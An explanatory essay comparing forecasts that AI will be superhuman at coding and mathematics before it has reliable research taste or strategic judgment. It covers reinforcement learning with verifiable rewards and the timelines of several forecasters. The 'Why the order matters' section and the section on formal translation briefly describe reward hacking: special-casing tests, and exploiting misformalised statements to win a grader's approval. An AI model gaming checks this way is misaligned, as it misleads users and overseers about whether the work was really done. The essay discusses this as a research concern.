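# Forecasts that superhuman coding and mathematics will precede sound judgment

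## What do these forecasts claim?

Some forecasters expect AI systems to be far better than people at coding and mathematics for years before anyone can rely on their judgment about which question to study or which plan to follow. Others expect judgment to arrive with those skills or soon after. The models of late 2026 show the contrast between technical skill and judgment. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, certified it the next day. Later that month Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in his newsletter thezvi,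 described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, since it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

### Checkable work and judgment

A *verifiable domain* is a field in which a program can quickly check whether an answer is right. Formal mathematics is the clearest example. Suppose a model writes a proof in Lean that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p above 3. The Lean checker goes through the proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. People can trust the result without following the argument, and in the Riemann case, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the proof. Well-tested software comes close to this standard because its tests can run in minutes, although a program may pass every test and still be badly written.

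When answers are easy to check, developers can use the checks to train a model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the developer gathers many problems that a program can mark. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program marks each attempt, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average mark is 0.25, so in a common version of the method each passing attempt counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems at many levels of difficulty. Because no person has to mark the attempts, the process can repeat as often as the computing budget allows.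 *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the uneven abilities of current models, gives the standard explanation for that unevenness, which is that RLVR favours tasks on which good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

A *hard-to-verify task* is one where people can judge the quality of the work only after a long delay, with a lot of resources, or through disputed human assessments. Two skills at such tasks matter most in this debate.

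*Research taste* is skill at choosing questions and experiments, and at interpreting results, so that little effort and computing power is wasted. For example, researchers who can fund only two of ten proposed experiments will learn how those two turn out, but probably never how the other eight would have. Even a year later, there is no obvious way to grade their choice, and a training program would need thousands of such grades.

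*Strategic judgment* is skill at choosing aims and plans over long periods when the measure of success is unclear. For example, five years after a company decides to enter a new market, its directors may still disagree about whether the goal was profit, market share or just survival, and luck will have affected all three.

*Sound judgment* serves here as the umbrella term for research taste, strategic judgment and good practical sense on ambiguous tasks. These need not arrive together. Mowshowitz's complaint about Astra concerns practical sense, yet the same model took first place on TasteVal, a benchmark that is supposed to measure taste in experimental research. (Mowshowitz suspects that it measures something closer to experimental design, and he passes on a warning that it has serious problems.)

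### What counts as superhuman

"Superhuman" can mean better than the median professional, better than the best person alive, or far faster than any team. Forecasters use all three definitions, often without noting the difference.

Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in July 2026, said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do. A prediction market, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, sets a higher standard, requiring AI to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists can solve. In October 2025, its traders gave that a 19% chance. The market pays out to nobody if artificial general intelligence comes first.

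Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, sets a still higher standard. His "vastly superhuman" system formally proves or disproves a mathematical statement within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. The Riemann proof does not by itself show that such a system exists, because Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach before Claude outpaced him.

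*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, gives the most exact definition of superhuman coding. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than an AI company's best engineer, and of which the company could run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers carrying out experiments in code, but not coming up with the ideas or setting priorities.

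The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that scenario, now uses a milestone that is easier to picture, the *automated coder*. It is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the group moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Whether a system counts as superhuman also depends on how often it has to succeed. Many forecasts rest on the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded around half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. Requiring a higher success rate can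 shorten the horizon enormously. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas. He expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years to decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be perhaps hours or days. Someone who can easily discard its failures might call such a system superhuman, but someone who needs it to be right nine times in ten hardly would.

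### Order, length and what closes the gap

A forecast about coding, mathematics and judgment makes up to three claims: the order in which the skills will arrive, how long the gap between them will last, and what will close it.

Hilton forecasts that AI will master mathematics before most white-collar work, that the lag will plausibly be two to five years or more, and that AI companies will close it, at least in part, by paying for slow and expensive feedback from long real-world tasks. Someone could accept the order and reject the other two claims. If coding became superhuman in January and judgment followed in June, Hilton would be right about the order but wrong about the length of the lag, which is what most readers take from the forecast.

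Keeping the dates separate also helps when forecasters revise them. About a year after his original essay, Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that if anything he had underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. That revision moves only the mathematics date earlier, so the gap gets longer if the date for white-collar work stays the same.

Most of these forecasts are of two kinds. In a *gap forecast*, AI is superhuman in verifiable domains for years before its judgment is reliable. In a *generalization forecast*, training on verifiable work, along with other training, produces reliable judgment with little delay. The generalization forecast depends on *transfer*, which occurs when training on one kind of task improves performance on another, as when a model that has practised proofs also becomes better at planning an experiment. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,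 rejects one form of transfer. In a post reported in Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026), he wrote that progress where evaluation is automatic does not carry over to tasks that need experiments in the real world.

The gap could be short even if transfer fails. In the *research feedback loop*, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so whatever judgment requires gets discovered sooner. Suppose judgment is four years away at today's pace of progress. If coding AIs tripled that pace, the wait would drop to sixteen months. Greenblatt, in a reply to Hilton, gives tripling as an example of what fully automated research engineering might do. Two people who agree on how much progress judgment needs can therefore disagree by years about when it will arrive. Hilton deliberately leaves this loop out of his forecast. The podcaster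 Dwarkesh Patel begins his interview in *Ryan Greenblatt* by asking whether AI research is verifiable enough for the loop to run on checkable skills.

### Who expects what to lag

Forecasters who expect some abilities to lag behind mathematics and code disagree about which ones. Hilton expects AI to lag in most white-collar jobs. Greenblatt agreed in his reply, but said he would agree more strongly if the statement were about fully automating AI research instead. His own essay singles out research taste at the level of the top human experts, which he put at least several years away at the current rate of progress. That estimate is tentative, since he also gave a little under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

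In L Rudolf L's *A history of the future 2025 2040* (2025), a scenario by a pseudonymous blogger, models are superhuman at coding and mathematics in 2028, but their research taste lags. People still steer companies and governments into the early 2030s because the models remain roughly human-level on long projects with ambiguous measures of success. One commenter objected to "roughly human-level", arguing that if the models were as good as professionals at such projects, the scenario's world should be speeding up much more than it does, so they must be below human level or only average.

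Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require any research taste, but they estimate that the first such system will have at least the taste of the median researcher at a leading AI company. Its taste would then only have to improve from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, a much smaller gap than "most white-collar jobs".

A single profession can involve both work that can be checked and work that requires judgment. A reader of Hilton's essay reported getting the impression from some mathematicians that the big bottleneck in their field is deciding what to prove. A checker can confirm the proof of a lemma but can't determine whether the lemma was worth stating.

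| Forecaster and date | What comes first | What lags | By how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| L Rudolf L, February 2025 | Superhuman coding and mathematics, in 2028 | Research taste; long projects with ambiguous measures of success | Into the early 2030s |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder; median 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic | At most, research taste above the median researcher's | No figure |
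| Hilton, second half of 2025 | Vastly superhuman mathematics, plausibly within 4–8 years | Most white-collar work | 2–5 years or more |
| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated coder; median mid-2028 | Outside the milestone, which concerns software engineering only | No figure |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, April 2026 | Very large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, in 2026 | Research taste of top experts | At least several years at the 2026 rate of progress |
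| Tsimerman, in Understanding AI, July 2026 | What professional mathematicians do, "very shortly" | Nothing specified | No figure |

Averaging the last column would be a mistake because the forecasts measure different intervals. Hilton's two to five years is the gap between mathematics and office work, while Greenblatt's "several years" runs from the spring of 2026 to expert-level taste. A system could take over much ordinary office work while its choice of experiments stayed mediocre, which would close Hilton's gap but not Greenblatt's.

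The conditions also differ. Hilton sets aside the feedback loop, catastrophes and coordinated slowdowns. Lifland and Jurkovic include the feedback loop but assume no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains. The entries also make different kinds of claims. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 is a median, so he thinks a later date is as likely as an earlier one. Hilton calls his picture plausible, which is a much weaker claim. L Rudolf L wrote a deliberately specific story, which can be instructive even if every date in it is wrong.

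### Why the order matters

A system that is strong at measurable goals and weak at unmeasured ones may satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose. For example, a coding model under pressure to make a test suite pass may special-case the tests instead of fixing the program, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Mowshowitz found Astra very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, but warned that this might not match the user's intent. People can correct such a system while they can still follow its work, which is harder when the output is a 17-million-line proof or a month of experiments on the next model. If judgment arrived with the technical skill, the system could at least notice when a passing result had missed the point. But it might not act on what it noticed, since a system can understand what its user wanted and still do what the grader rewards.

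## Which forecasts expect a gap of several years?

Jacob Hilton, L Rudolf L and Ryan Greenblatt published forecasts within about fourteen months of one another, and all three expect checkable work to run years ahead of something else. They disagree about what will lag, and Hilton and L Rudolf L nearly contradict each other on office work.

### Hilton: mathematics before office work

Hilton, who does theoretical research on AI alignment, wrote *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* in the second half of 2025. That July, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. He called vastly superhuman mathematics a serious possibility within four to eight years, between 2029 and 2033. He thought that for several years around then, AI might still do worse than people at most white-collar jobs,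 and world GDP growth might stay below 10% a year. Growth could still be well above its recent rate of around 3%.

Hilton's "vastly superhuman" system needs a couple of hours for a proof that might take a mathematician ten years. Ten years of full-time work is roughly 20,000 hours, so the system would be about 10,000 times faster. But a system could meet this standard by proving only the statements it is given, without ever proposing a conjecture worth proving. The definition also doesn't cover problems that would take a mathematician longer than ten years, so Hilton expects progress on open problems to be widespread but very uneven.

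In 2026 Hilton described a broader scenario in which AI surpasses people at every mathematical task within the next decade or so, including explaining theories and building them, which takes taste as well as proof. He only assumed this for an essay on what human mathematicians would do in such a world, so it shouldn't count as a revised forecast.

The original forecast's lag of two to five years or more is roughly how long companies might need to set up ways to collect slow, expensive feedback from real work, whereas most of what AI needs to learn mathematics is already in place. Adding the lag to his dates for mathematics implies that AI would match people at most office jobs between 2031 and 2038, or later. The early end of that range fits poorly with his claim that AI will probably not be automating more than a few percent of the economy by 2033. If AI reaches his mathematics milestone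 early, both forecasts can hold only if the lag is longer than two years or employers are slow to use AI they could buy.

Hilton supports the claim about 2033 partly by extrapolating revenue. AI companies were taking in tens of billions of dollars a year, which he put at around 0.01% of world GDP. OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in four years, or about 78% a year. If the whole industry grew tenfold twice, its revenue would be a hundred times larger by 2033, around 1% of world GDP. The starting figure is rough, since 0.01% of world GDP (a little over $100 trillion) is only about $10 billion. Starting from $30 billion would give a share nearer 3%.

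The bigger problem with the extrapolation is that it measures sales. Hilton concedes that AI companies won't capture all the value they create. If customers gained five dollars for every dollar they paid, revenue of 1% of GDP would mean value worth 5% of GDP. Employers can also be slow to buy a system that already does the job well. So even if revenue is only 1% of GDP in 2033, AI could already outperform most office workers, with the economy lagging rather than the AI's judgment.

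Hilton gives no probabilities. He sets aside the feedback loop, catastrophes and coordinated slowdowns because other people discuss them at length, though he doesn't dismiss any of them, so his forecast is conditional. Greenblatt replied that leaving out the loop "might be doing a lot of the work". Hilton answered that AI research might be different, and left it for another discussion. So he hasn't stated a view on when AI will acquire research taste, although readers often cite him as if he had.

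### L Rudolf L: a feedback loop that disappoints

L Rudolf L's scenario, from February 2025, includes the feedback loop that Hilton leaves out. The loop starts, and the results are underwhelming.

The forecast puts mathematics first, with Google DeepMind solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025–26, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. AI produces almost the entire solution, using an enormous search through possible proofs and some tricks specific to that area of mathematics. A few more prize problems are solved in 2027, and by then scientists hand the theoretical part of almost any project to an AI.

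In 2028 Anthropic has its models work on improving themselves, and they become superhuman at coding, mathematics and AI research. But the research still depends on experiments that use a lot of computing power. Although the models are vastly superhuman at any short task, they do not seem vastly superhuman at research taste.

Taste that is not "vastly" superhuman could still be as good as the best researcher's, or somewhat better. L Rudolf L describes a gap in 2028 between two skills of the same AI, one far above human level and the other perhaps only near it. Hilton's AI, by contrast, is worse than the people whose jobs it might take.

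By about 2030 the scenario has several grades of ability:

- In mathematics and code, where feedback is easy to get and there is a lot of room to improve, the models are far beyond people.
- On sales calls they are better than every human, though by less, because there is only so much a sales call can achieve.
- With large bodies of records, such as legal precedents, they are superhuman at finding patterns and applying them to new cases.
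- On long projects with ambiguous measures of success they are roughly human-level.

This picture is more gradual than a split between checkable work and judgment. A sales call can't be checked as rigorously as a formal proof, but it either produces a sale or doesn't, and a company can make thousands of them.

In L Rudolf L's scenario, the people who still run companies and governments delegate more as the models improve, and by 2040 AIs do even the most senior executive jobs. The gap that opens in 2028 therefore closes sometime between the early 2030s and 2040. The characters expect it to close through longer training tasks and a growing stock of lessons that AIs pass to one another, but both are expensive and nobody in the story is sure they will work.

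The scenario gives dates for its events but no probabilities. It also depends on AI systems staying more or less under control throughout, since a serious loss of control would end the story early. L Rudolf L doesn't treat the slow path as settled even within the story, where a much sharper acceleration is still possible as of the end of 2027.

### Greenblatt: enormous software tasks, mediocre taste

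Greenblatt made the estimates in his Redwood Research post in February and March 2026. He thought that the models publicly available on 1 March, in a good setup, already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. Starting from that estimate, he forecast a horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026.

The same models looked much weaker outside that class. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, written around the same time, Greenblatt put the time horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour on METR's standard tasks, at an 80% success rate. The stricter success rate explains part of the difference, but even at 50%, he estimated that the horizon on easily checked tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's, and possibly well over 100 times. He had expected a factor of about four.

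Greenblatt had also run his own trials. In two of them, he gave the AI software projects that he thought would take a person between three and thirty years. With an hour or two of written guidance and some later nudging, it did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. In another, he asked it to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones deserved the effort, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. These are one person's estimates, and Greenblatt didn't say what the tasks were, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. The difference is still large for trials that used the same setup.

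A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Redwood Research's post read the long horizons differently. Suppose a company gave a project to an endless supply of engineers, each of whom worked on it for a few days and then left. If the project were to rebuild an existing program, and came with a full set of tests, each engineer could fix a failing test before leaving, and the program would eventually be finished. By that standard, a task worth years of labour might need a horizon of only a few days or a week.

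Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely. He added that a week on the new measure would matter far more than a week on the old one, since an AI that could do it might speed up AI research a lot. The objection still makes the headline number somewhat less impressive, because a horizon of decades suggests an engineer who can sustain a plan for decades, while the evidence is also compatible with many short-term workers and a good list of tests.

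Greenblatt uses "taste and judgment" to mean making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He thought AI had quite bad taste in many fields, and that its taste was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He often found poor taste to be the main obstacle in loosely specified programming work, and it seemed to limit code quality even with an exact specification. The gap he describes therefore also exists within coding. Hilton allows for this too when he says that easily checked software should stay close to mathematics while fuzzier software lags.

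Greenblatt estimated that, at the current rate of progress, AI was at least several years away from expert taste. Expert taste here means using expensive experiments as efficiently as the top human experts do.

### How "several years" fits with 26% by 2028

In the same post, Greenblatt gave about a 26% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, less than three years after the post. By full automation he means that firing every human involved would slow the work by only about 5%. The two forecasts seem to contradict each other, and quoting only one would misrepresent his view.

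The 26% forecast leaves a 74% chance that full automation comes later, which resolves most of the tension. Greenblatt also forecast a slightly weaker milestone called parity, a term he takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A company reaches parity in AI research when it would do better to fire all its human researchers and programmers than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and a median date of early 2031, almost five years after he wrote, which fits "at least several years" well enough.

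The words "at the current rate" explain the 26%. If expert taste was five years away at the pace of April 2026, reaching it by the end of 2028 would mean covering 60 months of progress in 33, so research would have to average about 1.8 times its old pace. Greenblatt expects AI to speed up AI research as it improves, so he can think this much acceleration unlikely and still give it a substantial chance. Hilton set that feedback loop aside and so cannot appeal to it.

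Research could also speed up before AI has expert taste. As Greenblatt understands it, a lot of current progress comes from fairly unexciting research that needs few new ideas, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could accelerate it a good deal. He thought moderate improvements might turn AIs into such engineers, though people would still have to supply ideas and some of the taste. This doesn't explain full automation, which would require something to replace those people.

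Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and a 26% chance of full automation by then. Any company that has fully automated its research has also reached parity, so if parity arrives by the end of 2028, these figures imply about an 87% chance that full automation does too. This suggests that if progress is fast, he expects AI to go quickly from being worth more than all the researchers to barely needing them, and that he expects a gap of several years mainly if progress is slower. The inference is weak because he warns that his numbers shift when he thinks about them again. They also mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, and he says this omission may be a mistake.

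Subtracting one forecast date from another can give a misleading gap, as Greenblatt's forecasts show. His next research milestone after parity is AI that beats the top human expert in any important field of research that can be done remotely. His median dates for the two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years, provided that parity comes before 2035.

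Subtracting the published median date for coding from the one for judgment can overstate the lag between them. Suppose that each of two successive steps independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median length of each step is one year. But the chance that both are quick is only 36%, so the median date for finishing both is eleven years away. Subtracting the first step's median from that gives ten years for the second step, which is more likely to take one.

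### A scenario in which coding is late too

Some forecasts put coding ahead of taste without expecting a gap of several years. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), published on 6 November 2025, is a scenario written over three Sundays. Its author called it a very central story of how he expects AI to develop, though he no longer endorsed some of its details. In the scenario, AI companies don't fully automate their coding until January 2033. Until then, AIs work like an unlimited supply of junior programmers, while people keep the complex, high-stakes engineering, for which good training feedback is hard to get.

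The story then splits into two branches. In one, the new coding model already has the research taste of the median researcher at its company, and a successor matches the best about a month later. In the other, AI's research taste starts at around the 30th percentile of company researchers and reaches the top human level in late 2034, nearly two years after coding. Coding comes before judgment in both, as Greenblatt and L Rudolf L expect, but the lag is short. Romeo makes coding depend on some of the same things that judgment needs, so less remains to be done once coding arrives.

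His scenario also reverses Hilton's order. By the second half of 2032, AI does around half of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy, but coding is still not fully automated. AI revenue is then about 5% of world GDP, five times Hilton's extrapolation for 2033.

### What lags in each forecast

The forecasts give lags between different pairs of milestones, so they are easier to compare at a single date. All four include a definite prediction about judgment or office work by 2031.

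| Forecast | Mathematics and code in 2031 | Judgment and office work in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton | Mathematics plausibly vastly superhuman; easily checked code close to it | AI below people at most white-collar jobs |
| L Rudolf L | Both far beyond the human level | AI does most office work; roughly human-level on long, ambiguous projects |
| Greenblatt | Already past a horizon of years to decades on easily checked software, which he expected in 2026 | About even odds that AI is worth more to a leading company's research than all its human researchers |
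| romeo | Junior coding automated; the most complex coding still needs people | AI on its way to half of 2024's economic tasks; research taste still below the top researchers' |

Hilton and L Rudolf L sound most alike on mathematics but differ widely in the last column. In L Rudolf L's story, an OpenAI model does a lot of office work without frequent correction in 2027, and by the end of the decade office workers in rich countries mainly supervise AIs. If that happened, Hilton would be wrong about white-collar jobs, even though humans in the story still choose the strategy. L Rudolf L's lag covers far fewer tasks than Hilton's, only those where nobody can tell for years whether the plan was good.

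At the highest level of skill, Greenblatt's lag is narrower still in scope, since it concerns the taste of the best experts in one profession, but he also sees poor judgment in everyday programming. Hilton describes the broadest lag and says the least about research.

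## Why would work that can be checked improve faster?

Hilton, L Rudolf L and Greenblatt all expect mathematics and code to come first, partly because a program can easily check the results. These checks provide the scores that a model learns from during training, and once the model is in use, they let it find its own mistakes and try again. Greenblatt admitted that he hadn't properly accounted for the two benefits together.

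### Marks that don't depend on human skill

A model trained only to imitate experts is unlikely to become much better than they are. Training it with a check can take it further, because the check works even on answers that no person could have produced. In Go, a simple program can determine who won, however strange the moves were, so a system can play millions of games against itself and learn from the winning play. Hilton argues in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that researchers needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman AI in board games and video games, where scoring was easy and automatic, and he expects the same in mathematics.

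In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized the idea into a "verifier's law": the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far. But he notes that a benchmark that can't be marked quickly and objectively would struggle to become popular. His evidence therefore includes few of the tasks that could count against the law.

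A system that learns Go by playing itself always faces an opponent about as strong as it is, so the games stay at a useful level of difficulty. A system learning mathematics has no such opponent and needs a supply of problems instead. Hilton argues that a fixed collection of human solutions can't take a model beyond human ability. For this reason he thought a temporary slowdown in mathematics was possible, though he wouldn't have bet on one.

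### Hilton's two ingredients

Hilton thinks that two ingredients, along with enough scale, would probably be sufficient for superhuman mathematics.

One is *automatic problem generation*, in which an AI would write new problems that cover most of the mathematics people care about and get harder in small steps. The small steps keep enough problems at the difficulty RLVR needs, where some attempts pass and others fail. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves half the time, the results will be mixed 99% of the time. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, that figure falls below 1%, and nearly all the computing power is wasted.

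The other is *reliable informal-to-formal translation*, which turns problems and proofs in ordinary mathematical language into a formal language such as Lean. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. For example, if a translation of the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the resulting statement is trivial to prove, and Lean will accept the proof. A model in training would be rewarded for proofs that rely on such errors, which is a form of reward hacking. Hilton considers translation basically a coding problem, not far beyond the models of 2025. He doesn't think developers can avoid it by working only in the formal language, because it would be hard to capture in a purely formal system which problems mathematicians find interesting.

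Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used early versions of both ingredients. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a language model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean. AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems. For a very hard problem, it generated variants and trained only on those. It solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest.

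Research mathematics is harder to translate. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, warns that headline results can overstate the end-to-end reliability of automatic translation, and that this is a greater concern for research-level theorems. Hilton didn't think either ingredient explained much of what AI could do in mathematics by 2025, but he expected them to matter more as models approached and passed human level. AlphaProof shows that they work for competition problems, but his claim that they would be enough beyond that is a prediction.

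The argument that AI improves faster at work that is easy to check also covers only part of mathematics, because no proof checker can judge whether a theory is illuminating. In 2026 Hilton wrote that AI would probably be superhuman at purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade. For mathematics as a whole, he said only that superhuman AI was the most likely eventual outcome.

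### Could AI check ordinary proofs?

A commenter on Hilton's essay doubted that formal proofs were necessary, and guessed that the gold-medal results of 2025 came from AI that could check informal proofs fairly robustly. People have also mostly got better at mathematics by checking informal proofs, so the method might keep working as AI improves.

An AI that reliably finds flaws in informal proofs might also find them in work that Lean can't check, such as an analysis of sales data. The commenter expected that if this skill carried over, AI would also become very capable in other fields where work is fairly easy to check, including some that matter more than mathematics for AI research and the economy. The gap would then be narrower than Hilton expects.

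Hilton agreed that formal translation hadn't produced the Olympiad results, but guessed that the training had depended on known numerical answers or reference solutions, which aren't available for unsolved problems. He also argued that the formal route seemed natural because machine learning systems are less robust than people by default and AI was already better than most mathematicians at using formal proof systems. He said he wasn't confident about this.

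Experiments outside mathematics give the commenter some support. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an AI checker that judges whether another AI has completed a task on a computer. The checker agreed with human judges as often as they agreed with one another. It hardly ever accepted failed work, while two earlier checkers accepted at least 22% and 45% of failures. But matching human judges is a lower standard than Lean's. If people can't tell a good answer from a slightly better one, a checker that only agrees with them won't help a model learn the difference.

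The results in law are less encouraging. *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared AI checkers with a simple majority vote among several answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, the checkers beat the vote for only one model, a small one with three billion parameters, and by only about 1.4%. Stronger checkers may do better.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests why the results vary so much. Checking helped more with Sudoku and competition mathematics, where a model can test an answer against the rules of the problem. It helped less on tasks where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. For example, if a model can't recall which year a treaty was signed, it can't catch a wrong date by looking at it again. Research taste may belong with these tasks, since recognising a good question probably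 takes much of the skill needed to think of one.

### Checks while the model works

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research explains AI's success on large software projects mainly by what happens after training. The AI first writes a set of tests for the program. It then writes code, runs the tests and changes the code in response to failures, repeating this for as long as its budget allows. It still makes bad decisions, but it usually has a chance to correct them before they ruin the project. Several AIs can write tests separately, so one AI's oversight is less likely to spoil the whole set.

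This only works if good tests are easy to write and run, and if the AI can improve the program bit by bit. Some software can't be improved this way even when it is easy to test. Greenblatt's examples are systems that run many processes at once and programs that depend heavily on algorithms. Failed attempts also have to be harmless. Another commenter on Hilton's essay pointed out that a mathematician can throw away a failed proof and start again, while very few real-world tasks allow this.

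*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, measures how far AI can get under good conditions. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests that the model never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, a task that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The original programs may have been in the models' training data, which could inflate the scores, but the models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised.

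Opus 4.7 led with 56% of tasks solved when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark in June. The benchmark's developers, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 466* (2026), said the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. These figures show rapid progress on checkable work, but not how much of it came from better training and how much from better use of tests.

Greenblatt has a view on that question. He sorts tasks into three tiers, which are easiest to see with an example of each:

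- **The AI can check its own work.** It rebuilds a program and compares the output with the original's.
- **Only the trainer can check.** The AI diagnoses patients from old records, and the trainer knows what doctors later discovered.
- **Anyone would find it hard to check.** The AI chooses a research programme for the next five years.

Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more between the software task and the diagnosis than between the diagnosis and the research programme. If he is right, the scores a model gets in training explain only a small part of software's lead, because the diagnosing model could get plenty of scores too. Most of the lead would come from the model checking its work as it goes. A way for AI to check its own diagnoses could then improve them a lot without retraining the model.

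Greenblatt offers this as an impression and gives no scores for the tiers. To test it, researchers could give one model the same tasks twice, once with the means to check its work and once without.

### What a check does to a long task

Checks during the work could matter so much because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins everything. Without checks to catch errors, the model completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

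Now suppose the model has a perfect check and up to three tries at each step. It fails a step only if all three tries fail. The probability of that is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Its chance of completing all 20 steps rises to over 99%.

A check that catches only half the errors is much less useful, even if it never rejects correct work. Each try has a 2.5% chance of producing an error that the check misses and a 2.5% chance of producing one that it catches, in which case the model tries again. The chance of getting a step right within three tries is 0.95 × (1 + 0.025 + 0.025²), or about 97.4%, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right is about 59%.

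| | 20 steps | 100 steps | Longest task with at least even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| Check that catches half the errors | 59% | 7% | 26 steps |
| Perfect check | Over 99% | 99% | About 5,500 steps |

More tries would hardly help the model with the weaker check, because extra computing power alone can't separate the wrong answers that pass from the right ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that however many tries a model gets, its success rate can't exceed the proportion of accepted answers that are correct. Here that is 0.95/0.975, which is again about 97.4% per step. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had drawn the same contrast between proof checkers, which never pass a wrong proof, and unit tests or AI judges, which sometimes do.

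The calculation also suggests why checkable work would improve faster, as well as starting from a higher level. Suppose a better model makes errors on 2.5% of steps instead of 5%. The longest task it can complete half the time roughly doubles, whether it has no check or the check that catches half the errors. With the perfect check and three tries, that task becomes eight times as long, because the chance of three failures in a row falls by a factor of 2³. The same improvement in the model therefore lengthens the tasks it can do much more where checking is reliable. Greenblatt believes that large, easily checked software tasks have already reached a stage where each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, since an AI that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes could in principle go on indefinitely.

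All of these figures assume independence, so the chance of an error is the same at every step whatever happened before, each retry has the same 95% chance of success, and the weaker check has a fresh 50% chance of catching each error. Repeated attempts can work very well on a task that suits this assumption. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had small models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, which takes over a million moves with 20 disks. Instead of using an outside check, they sampled answers for each move until one led by a set number of votes. If a model is right 95% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, a lead of three votes picks the right one 99.985% of the time. But the puzzle was already divided into tiny steps, with a known method for solving it, and nobody can divide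 a business strategy that way.

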